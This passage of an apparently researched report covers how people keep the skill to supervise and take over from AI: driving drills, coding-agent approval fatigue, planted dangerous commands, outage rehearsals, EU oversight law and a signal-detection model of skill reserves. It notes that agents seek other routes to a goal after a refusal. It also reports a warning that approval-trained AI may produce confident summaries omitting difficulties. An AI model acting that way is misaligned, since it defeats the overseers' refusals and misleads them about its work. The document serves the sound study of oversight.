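*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o and by versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the human figures come from other research that used different questions. A surprising event also makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they think alike.

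A company might try to avoid the problem by having one developer's model write drills about another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested a similar idea in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models that judged whether claims were true. They mostly compared judgements read from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading these judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

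Their formula for shared error explains why. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Lower correlation reduces only the second part. A partner from another family that makes more mistakes of its own can cancel the benefit.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how this could affect drills. If the supervised AI mishandles a proportion *p* of the kinds of situation it meets, and the generator fails to produce an equal proportion, the drills cover (1 − *p*) × (1 − *ρ*) of the AI's failures, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of gaps. When *p* is 10 percent, coverage is 90 percent if the gaps are unrelated, 67 percent at a correlation of 0.26, and 58 percent at 0.36. These figures are again only illustrations, because the correlations don't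 come from drills.

Writing a drill is also a different task from answering a question. People can describe an optical illusion that still fools them, and a language model might write a drill that it would fail. The studies of shared errors are therefore a good reason to test a generator's coverage, but not a way to estimate it.

Repetition is easier to check. A trainer can request 1,000 drills and group them by what misleads the supervisor and what the right response is. If nearly all fall into 12 groups, the supervisor essentially has 12 kinds of drill, even if the names, places and weather vary. This count doesn't show which kinds are missing.

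### Ways to widen coverage

Real incident records are the best protection against a shared blind spot, because real events aren't limited to what a model can generate. They also show how often each kind of failure occurs, so a trainer can give more practice to the common ones. But such records can have gaps. Each clip in Wang and Zhou's collection centres on the moment the system switched off, so the collection contains no failures that the driver never noticed. Near misses that other road users reported, or that engineers later found in the sensor data, would fill part of this gap. Records also can't include a new kind of failure until it has happened once.

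People can also look for what the generator has missed. A company could pay experienced drivers, or customers who have had trouble with the system, for each realistic failure they find that isn't in the current drills. The *A-Eye* experiment offers some support for relying on people's sense of danger. The researchers retrained the AI on 50 situations in which the safety driver had intervened because of a pedestrian. On a test of dangerous situations, its overlap score for marking pedestrians was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.54 after training with a similar number of extra pedestrians in ordinary scenes, and 0.46 with neither. Most of the gain came from seeing more pedestrians, and the human-chosen situations added a little.

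Those situations came from a deliberately undertrained AI, whose safety driver had to intervene every 3.3 kilometres on average. Finding the mistakes of a good system would take far longer. People who search for failures may also concentrate on dramatic ones, as the planners before Three Mile Island did when they studied large pipe breaks.

Another remedy is to combine generators that work in different ways. In *ML-SceGen*, Xiao, Sun and Lin (2025) use a logic program to list the turns that cars can make at a junction without traffic controls. A language model then changes speeds and positions to make a situation more dangerous. For three cars at a junction of three roads, the program reduces eight combinations to four by treating rotated versions as the same. Unlike a language model, the program won't leave out a turn just because people seldom write about it.

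Even this list has a gap, because the program ignores which car makes which turn. This is harmless at a junction of three roads. For three cars and four roads, the program lists ten cases, but if each car arrives by a different road, it merges some situations that are different. In one, the three cars leave by three different roads, while in another, two of them head for the same road and could collide. A search through recorded traffic might find the missing conflict, so using both methods would be safer than relying on either alone.

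When several generators contribute, a trainer should pool their drills rather than keep only those that most of them propose. In the Colombian law results, the majority was often wrong when at least one model was right. Similarly, a drill that only one generator proposes may be the valuable one, provided it passes the usual checks.

Trainers can also make drills depend less on the cause of a failure, as the symptom-based procedures for reactors do. On the road, one useful symptom is looming, the way a vehicle ahead seems to grow as a car approaches it. Wang and Zhou modelled how people brake in response to looming. When a car was following another vehicle, a takeover was more likely if looming exceeded what their model predicted a human driver would allow.

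A driver could practise noticing when the car is approaching something too fast, whether the cause is a faulty sensor, a bad plan or a vehicle that the AI does not recognise. This would help with failures nobody has listed, as long as they produce the same symptom and call for the same response. It would not help a driver whose car is steering gently towards the wrong side of an empty road.

### Testing a generator on incidents it has not seen

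An operator can estimate coverage directly by checking whether a generator's drills match real incidents it had no information about. Suppose a company has records of 200 takeovers in which the AI failed. It sets aside the latest 50 and lets the generator use the other 150. The generator produces a fixed number of drills, such as 500, and reviewers count how many of the 50 incidents have a match among them.

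A generator that produces a million scenarios might match almost every incident, but no supervisor could practise them all. If supervisors will do 20 drills a year, the company should also measure how many incidents match the 20 it would choose.

Reviewers need a strict definition of a match. A drill and an incident could both involve "a vehicle ahead" even though one requires braking and the other steering around an obstacle. The two should match on what the AI got wrong, what the supervisor could have noticed and what the supervisor needed to do. To check whether reviewers are too generous, the company could mix in drills from an unrelated generator without telling them which are which.

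A language model's training data may also include the incidents, in which case the company would be testing the model's memory. The company should use incidents that happened after the training data ends or that never became public.

With 50 incidents, the coverage estimate would be fairly rough. If 30 had a match, the estimate would be 60 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent. Even if all 50 had a match, the drills could be missing about 6 percent of incidents. The unmatched incidents may be more useful than the percentage, since trainers can look for what they have in common and turn them into new drills. After that, those incidents can no longer serve as a test, and the company has to collect others.

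The estimate also applies only to the AI that was running when the incidents happened. A software update can fix many of the matched failures and leave the unmatched ones, so coverage may fall even if the generator hasn't changed. The company would need to repeat the test with new incidents after every major update.

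## Engineers who supervise AI agents: rehearsed outages and planted errors

Engineers supervise AI agents that write code. They also respond to outages (failures of a running service), which AI tools now investigate and sometimes fix too. Software companies can turn real failures into drills more easily than most employers, because AI agents usually log their work step by step. A trainer can replay a log up to the agent's mistake and see whether an engineer catches it.

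Software companies, too, have long rehearsed outages. They have practised catching the AI's own mistakes much less, and current evidence suggests that engineers often miss these even when the agent stops to ask for permission.

### What engineers look at

An engineer gives a coding agent a request, and the agent searches files, edits them and runs commands until it has a change to propose. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 such sessions from agents that run on the code-sharing site GitHub. The average session contained about 119 log entries and about 46 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command. An engineer who reads only the proposed change can't tell which files the agent looked at or what it did when a test failed.

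Experienced developers seldom follow an AI agent's log as it grows, according to interviews with 17 of them in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Twelve worked at the researchers' own company. The developers put their effort into agreeing a plan with the agent beforehand and checking the code afterwards. To save time, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only problems somebody thought to test for.

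These shortcuts are reasonable for small tasks, and the developers deliberately kept tasks small. But the shortcuts also leave developers poorly informed when something goes wrong. One developer said that new instructions didn't get a confused agent back on track, and that only stopping it, rewriting the request and starting again worked.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to these requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on it in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the company's agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they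 were being evaluated but not what for.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace most of these requests, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The breakdown below uses Anthropic's figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
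|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers may have been less careful than engineers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they had little to lose. People who click through requests quickly also see more of them, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent may partly reflect who reached the later requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment, so their false-alarm rates can't be compared. The company was also announcing a product that the comparison favours. But even if engineers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

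The bottom row of the table matters most for takeover readiness. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or about 5 percent. Auto mode runs whatever it allows, so an engineer who relies on it would not see those commands and would have to notice the damage afterwards. Auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the engineer's remaining decisions come when the agent is already in difficulty, another instance of Bainbridge's irony.

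Ordinary use shows a similar pattern, though it is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that engineers use their judgement more when the agent shows them something they can assess.

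Engineers can't assess some of the requests that agents ask them to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it accepts whatever code the script contains. Practice won't help an engineer who can't see what a command will do, so the company should fix the display before running drills.

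*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. It also notes that after a refusal, agents look for another way to reach their goal. A drill that ends when the engineer clicks "no" would therefore stop too early, much like a driving drill that ends when the driver takes the wheel.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

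Engineers who carefully check an agent's finished code may still approve the actions it takes along the way without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

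Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness needn't be the cause, since developers who approve freely may run into more problems. Still, the result gives employers little reason to rely on warnings, which also proved inadequate in the life-support experiment.

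The survey relied on developers' self-reports, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of submissions, mostly because people had rushed or failed basic checks. The participants don't represent developers in general, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Although 83 percent of them said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. An employer that adds drills should probably remove some of their other work.

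### How companies rehearse outages

Engineers who keep large services running practised for emergencies long before AI agents existed. Google began its Disaster Recovery Testing exercises in 2006. Over several days, staff disable real systems or pretend that an office is unreachable, for example after an earthquake, and teams elsewhere must keep services running. The exercises also test people, because a team may discover that the only colleague who knows how to restart a system is absent.

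Role play, which Google's engineers call the Wheel of Misfortune, takes fewer resources. One engineer acts as game master, often using a past outage as the script. Another plays the person on call and says which graph or log to open and what to do next, and the game master describes what happens. The player practices diagnosis and decision-making without putting a live service at risk. The exercise doesn't test whether the player would have noticed the failure, and a player who describes the right command may still be slow to carry it out.

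Deliberate fault injection, also called chaos engineering, causes failures in live systems. The best-known example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, shuts down random servers during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. Its main purpose is to make sure the service survives without human help, and when it does, nobody practises a takeover. Training people requires a fault that automatic recovery can't handle and a quick way to undo it.

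The best-known accounts of these methods come from the companies that use them and mostly describe weaknesses that an exercise exposed and engineers then fixed. They are good evidence that rehearsals find faults in systems, but they don't compare engineers who rehearsed with engineers who didn't, so they can't show how much rehearsing helped anyone handle the next real outage.

### When AI resolves the routine outages

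Engineers used to get much of their practice from small outages. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that this is ending, because AI tools now inspect alerts, form hypotheses and sometimes carry out the repair. He predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall but that complex incidents will take much longer, though he offers no data for this. Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident-response software and helped build a training simulation.

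The prediction is at least easy to test, as long as a company looks beyond its average resolution time. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year. Ninety are routine and take 30 minutes each, and ten are hard and take three hours each, so the average is 45 minutes. An AI tool then cuts routine incidents to five minutes, but the engineers are out of practice and need five hours for a hard one. The average falls to about 35 minutes, even though the incidents that need people now last two-thirds longer. A company should therefore report separately on the incidents that its AI could not resolve.

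Rootly and Uptime Labs developed a simulation in which an engineer leads the response to an outage at an imaginary online shop. The engineer investigates with ordinary monitoring tools while language models play colleagues, such as a chief executive who wants updates, much as AI plays the callers in Nashville's simulated emergencies. Kalache says the simulation feels real but does not report whether participants handled later outages better.

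A more direct drill for supervising AI would include the incident tool and make it report the wrong cause. Engineers should also practise with a tool that reports nothing, because the life-support experiment suggests that each kind of failure needs its own practice.

### Planted errors, unaided work and rest

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to keep supervisors of AI agents capable. They argue from earlier research and report no trial of the full set of measures, but there is relevant evidence for some of them.

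One drill is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. After a miss, the employer could give the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. A single miss is reason enough for a break, which disrupts little work, but not for retraining, since even a good reviewer will sometimes miss an error. Anthropic's experiment shows that a dangerous command can be planted safely by changing what the engineer sees but not what the computer will run.

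They also want people to do their underlying work regularly without AI. This should preserve the knowledge needed to judge an agent's output and keep someone in the organisation who understands the work. The evidence is mixed. Occasional practice seems to slow skill decay, but AI-free days did not maintain the Polish doctors' detection rate. The content of those sessions probably matters as much as holding them.

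Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, and enforced breaks limit how long they review without rest. The drop in refusals after 50 requests is a reason to try both, though Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward volume and stop people from giving approvals that benefit them. These changes address the pressure to deliver, which practice will not remove.

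### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later judge individual performance with data meant to improve oversight. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Engineers could tell each other what the planted errors look like, or flag anything unusual just in case. The paper leaves open how to balance these risks against the benefits.

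Reporting results for teams would ease both problems, because individuals would have less to fear and less to gain from gaming the test. It would also suit most companies, which could plant too few errors to score each person reliably.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think the harm to human thinking is exaggerated and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The contrast with search engines is convincing, but they also rely on people's own reports of declining attention. Those reports are weak evidence of lasting harm, and the colonoscopy studies don't settle the matter either.

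A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They may help, for example if agents group related actions so that people can review them together. But people often don't read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. The best evidence for this objection is Anthropic's finding that an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That is a good reason to let software screen routine commands, but it doesn't help with the dangerous commands the software allowed, almost all of which the testers approved too.

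The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules already call for oversight. They also describe how poor oversight could make AI worse. If developers train AI on approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that omit difficulties. They present this as a risk, not as something researchers have measured in deployed agents.

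### A drill from a recorded session

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session that would make a good drill. An agent was working on Azure SDK for Java, a collection of Microsoft's code. After 5.3 minutes, it tried to open a script at the wrong location and failed, although its own search had already found the right one. About three minutes later, it wrongly reported that the build was missing a setup step that gives it access to npm, a system for downloading software packages. A file the agent had already inspected contained the step, just before the command that installs the packages.

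The researchers used the session to illustrate two types of error, not to train anyone. The design below is therefore an untested proposal, and its times are starting points.

The engineer gets the original request, every file the agent had opened, and a replay of the log at its original speed. The trainer adds one invented event at the end, in which the agent asks for permission to add the "missing" step. The agent produced 105 log entries in the three minutes between its two errors, or one every 1.7 seconds, so the engineer can't read them all and has to choose what to check.

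The correct action is for the engineer to open the file, find the existing step and refuse the change. The trainer then turns the agent off, and the engineer writes a correct account of the setup by hand. Taking over when the agent fails to open the script would be premature, because agents often recover from such errors, but the failure is a reason to check what comes next more closely. In the sessions that Yan and colleagues analysed, a model given information about earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model without it, although this doesn't show that one error causes another.

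**The time limit.** The engineer has three minutes to decide and another ten to finish the work. Nothing irreversible happens if the engineer is slow, so the limits simulate ordinary work pressure. Before using the drill, a trainer should time several competent engineers and adjust the limits if many run out of time.

**The scoring.** Each stage gets its own mark, so that the feedback can address the one that failed.

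| Stage | What earns the mark | What to time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looks for evidence on the claim before answering the request | Report to first check |
| Diagnosing | Points to the existing step in the file | First check to correct explanation |
| Deciding | Refuses the change within three minutes | Report to refusal |
| Acting | Describes the setup correctly without the agent | Refusal to finished account |

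A second version, the sound session, looks almost the same, including the failed attempt to open the script, but the trainer has removed the setup step from the file. The agent's report is now true, so the engineer should approve the change, and refusing it counts as a false alarm. Without this version, an engineer could pass by refusing every request. An engineer who decides by coin toss would still get both versions right a quarter of the time, so the trainer needs many such pairs, in mixed order and with different files and steps.

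A language model could write those variations, and an ordinary program could check that one version of the file contains the step and the other lacks it. An expert should also confirm the original error, because the researchers call their error labels provisional. The drill covers a common kind of failure, since 39 percent of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often met output that was plausible but wrong. The drill would do little to prepare an engineer for a dangerous command, because that calls for a different check and may allow no time to read a file.

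Yan and colleagues mainly study when a supervisor should take over, using simulated projects. In one comparison, raising the cost of human control cut the human's share of the time from 76 to 14 percent, and errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per project. Their model assumes that the person is costly but reliable. If skill fades with disuse, a supervisor in control only 14 percent of the time will become less reliable, and a policy that looks best in the simulation could be worse in practice.

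### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

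These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Such systems include AI for employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, but an AI tool that helps keep critical digital infrastructure safe could be.

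The abilities in Article 14 correspond fairly well to noticing, diagnosing and deciding. For the last stage of a takeover, the article requires only that people can stop the system, not that they can do its work afterwards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count handing the work over to people as one form of effective oversight, and would judge oversight by how much it reduces harm.

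Neither article sets a test of competence or a schedule for checking it. A regulator could argue that Article 26 requires people to stay competent, because someone who has lost competence no longer has what the job requires. But it would have no fixed standard to apply, unlike the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor operators to pass an operating test every year.

### Who rehearses a takeover from AI

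Companies don't have to publish their drills, so outsiders can't easily tell how many practise taking over from AI. A small survey suggests that few do. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports that theCUBE Research questioned 25 technology and security leaders. Of the 19 whose organisations regularly used agents, none let the agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Yet only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI, and those tests may have concerned backups and recovery software more than people.

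Eleven of the 25 also admitted that they couldn't fully reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems. An engineer who takes over may need a record of those actions to undo the damage, because restarting the agent doesn't reverse the payments or changes it has already made. A company without that record also can't build drills from its own failures.

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that before introducing an AI tool, some hospitals now design a way to switch it off. Once it is off, staff have to do its share of the work for the same number of patients. A hospital could rehearse this by turning a tool off for a planned shift, with extra staff on hand, and recording how many cases fall behind and which errors occur.

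## A 2026 proposal for measuring whether people can still check AI's work

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, propose a way to measure how much checking skill people have lost and whether the skill they still have would last through a long AI outage. A hospital that switches off an AI tool for one planned shift learns how its staff cope that day, but neither of these things. The framework covers people who check work with the help of an automated checker, such as engineers who review software changes that an analysis program has already scanned. Its main measure is the share of errors these people would catch if the checker stopped working.

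### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

In the proposal's model, people and the checker each supply evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error, and extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose staff start with no special training and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. With the weakest checker in the model, they catch 47 percent of errors, and one unit of training raises this to 59 percent. With the strongest, the same training raises detection only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. The training costs the same either way, so an organisation with the better checker has less reason to pay for it. The skill would still be valuable during an outage, which is uncommon, because one unit of training then raises detection from 13 to 30 percent.

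Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods. Staff lose 15 percent of their trained skill each period, and the organisation can restore it through training or by leaving some routine work to people. It chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long spell without one.

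| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from observations. They show that a large weakness can develop without carelessness, even when organisations foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. It does worse than the other only during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other misses 23.0 percent.

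An organisation keeps even less skill if it can pass some of the harm on to others. With the middle checker, detection at the start of an outage falls from 50 to 23 percent when the organisation bears only 30 percent of the harm.

A regulator or employer could instead require staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time without the checker. In the model, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the strongest. It can be set without estimating how often outages happen, which few organisations could do from their own records.

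Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that needs human skill only when the AI fails. More reliable AI reduces that need, but workers who can change jobs prefer employers that build their skills, which gives firms another reason to keep people practising. This reason applies most to highly skilled workers, so a firm might neglect the less skilled ones it would also have to rely on in a failure. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A skill test could miss a lack of effort, because people may try harder when they know they're being tested.

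### The sensitivity index

To track skill, an organisation needs a score that doesn't rise when people merely become more willing to flag cases. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, written *d*′ and pronounced "dee-prime":

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. Similarly, *z*(90%) is 1.282, and *z*(5%) is −1.645, with the minus sign indicating a point below the middle.

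One can picture each case arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion varies around one average for sound cases and a higher average for cases with errors, and *d*′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer flags every case that arouses suspicion above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and flags more sound cases, but *d*′ stays the same.

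Staff at the middle organisation catch 50 percent of errors without the checker and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, so their *d*′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a *d*′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. With their existing skill, they could catch 79 percent of errors if they accepted false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases.

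The index can also correct for a hit rate that is high partly because the reviewer flags cases readily. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted errors but flags 20 percent of sound cases has a *d*′ of 2.12. With the same *d*′, a reviewer who flagged 5 percent of sound cases would catch only about 68 percent of the errors.

Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of *d*′, because in their model the squares from independent sources of evidence add up. Untrained people score 0.25. Staff at the middle organisation score 2.71, so their training accounts for 2.46. Catching 90 percent of errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a score of 8.56. Training would have to contribute 8.31 of that, about 3.4 times the staff's 2.46. With a 20 percent false-alarm rate, it would have to contribute only 4.26. An organisation that can investigate more false alarms during an outage therefore needs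 much less skill in reserve.

### Keeping skill in reserve

Staff who are skilled enough when the checker fails may fall below the required level before new training takes effect. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To still be at 1 in the third, they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

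In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to have an effect, the starting skill level must be the required level divided by *q*<sup>*L*−1</sup>. For the 90 percent target, staff would need a starting level of 8.31 × 1.37, or about 11.4, which means catching 96 percent of errors. A team that caught 90 percent on the first day would catch 81 percent three periods later.

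The reserve can be smaller if trained people are due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the outage maintains skills. It can be zero if the organisation can safely postpone its decisions until the checker works again. The same arithmetic could help an employer schedule drills, since staff who begin 37 percent above the requirement can go three periods before they need another drill. But the employer would first have to measure how quickly skills decline, which may vary between periods.

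### From the model to a readiness test

Test designers first describe the errors people must catch and the information they would still have without the checker. The cases should resemble those people would face during an outage. For example, if the checker is likely to fail because the work has changed, reviewers need to practice and be tested on cases from the new kind of work.

Reviewers then judge cases they have never seen, some with planted errors and some that independent experts have confirmed as sound. They judge one set with the checker and another without it, and the checker also judges the cases on its own. Swapping the sets between reviewers prevents an easy set from making one condition look better.

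Comparing the three scores can show whether people add anything when the checker is on. At the middle organisation, staff alone have a squared score of 2.71 and the checker alone has 6.25. If their evidence is independent and staff use it well, together they should reach 8.96 and catch 91 percent of errors. If together they reach only 6.25, they catch 80 percent and staff add nothing. Staff may be deferring to the checker or noticing the same errors it does, and the scores can't show which. The comparison works best when the checker reports a degree of suspicion, because a pass or fail discards information that people could use.

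Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can also show whether its score has dropped. If it has, the checker may already be missing errors even though nobody has declared an outage.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn that a candidate in a test that permits AI can hand in the AI's answer. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the AI floor. If the AI alone answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time and a candidate using it does so 90 percent of the time, the question provides only 1 − 0.8/0.9, or 11 percent, of the information about the candidate that it would provide without the floor. In a readiness test, the cases that people judge with the checker on should therefore include many errors that the checker misses.

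To find out how quickly skill fades, the organisation repeats the test with new cases after several months and records how much unaided checking each person has done in between. Training attendance is a poor substitute for this record. Simply comparing the two test scores would exaggerate the loss among top scorers because of regression to the mean. Gan and Gan reduce this problem by splitting each test into two halves and using one to correct for chance in the other.

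### What 100 errors and 100 sound cases can detect

With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d*′ at the middle organisation is about 0.25. Staff who score 1.645 could therefore have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The test is still precise enough to show that they can't catch 90 percent of errors at that false-alarm rate, since that would take a *d*′ of 2.93, about five standard errors above their score.

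Detecting gradual decline is much harder because it means comparing two imprecise scores. A fall in score usually needs to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. The next table applies the model's 15 percent loss per period to the middle organisation's staff, assuming they get no practice or training.

| Periods without practice | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | Fall in *d*′ | Fall divided by its standard error |
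|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.79 | 2.2 |

A test of this size would not give a reasonably clear warning until the share of errors reviewers caught had fallen from 50 to 22 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss after a single period, each test would need about 7,000 errors and 7,000 sound cases. Seventy reviewers could share that work by judging 100 of each, so the method, like the planted weapons at airports, is better suited to monitoring a large team than one person.

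Adding sound cases is an easy way to make the test more precise. With 400 sound cases and the same 100 errors, the standard error falls to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty at a low false-alarm rate comes from the sound cases.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Even a very large test measures only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody planted. Most evidence on how much this matters comes from automated checks. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied software that answers questions from databases and withholds answers that its checks rate as unreliable. It withheld 70 to 100 percent of planted errors but only 43.7 percent of its own errors.

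Natural errors can be hard to catch because nothing looks broken. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example. Somebody asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the software counts the rows with that state in the state column and answers 2. The true answer is 213, but the software missed most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The column exists and the arithmetic is right, so a person who checked only for obvious faults would approve the answer.

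Some errors are omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The first set of errors was too easy, so he began deleting passages as well as altering them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. People may be better or worse than AI at noticing such gaps, but a test would have to include deletions to measure this.

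An overall score also depends on the mix of errors in the test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one automated reviewer caught about 9 percent of planted citation errors and roughly half of the other kinds. It would score about 30 percent on a test where half the errors were citation errors, and about 51 percent on a test with no citation errors. An organisation should therefore report each kind of error separately, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in its real incidents.

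### What the model leaves out

The sensitivity index measures detection, which is mostly the noticing stage of a takeover. It does not measure how long people take, whether they understand the cause, or whether they can do the work by hand. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task and intervention as a separate process.

People can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts usually agreed less with the wrong ratings (equivalent to a *d*′ of about 1.0). But they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21 percent of the time) as after a correct one (17 percent). A readiness test should therefore record people's final decisions as well as any doubts.

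Several of the model's assumptions also lack direct evidence, including the assumption that people add information while the checker works. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. If staff add nothing while the checker works, their skill is valuable only during outages, so improving the checker gives the organisation no new reason to cut training.

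The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A software update could both break the checker and introduce new errors, and Yan and colleagues found that coding agents' errors tend to cluster. If errors are more common when the checker is broken, an organisation that relies on this assumption to minimise its expected costs will keep too little skill.

Improving a weak checker can make human skill more valuable instead of less when an organisation tolerates false alarms on fewer than about 2.3 percent of sound cases. The reserve calculation doesn't depend on any of this and needs only a target, a measured rate of loss and a realistic estimate of how long new training takes.

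### A study that follows teams for years

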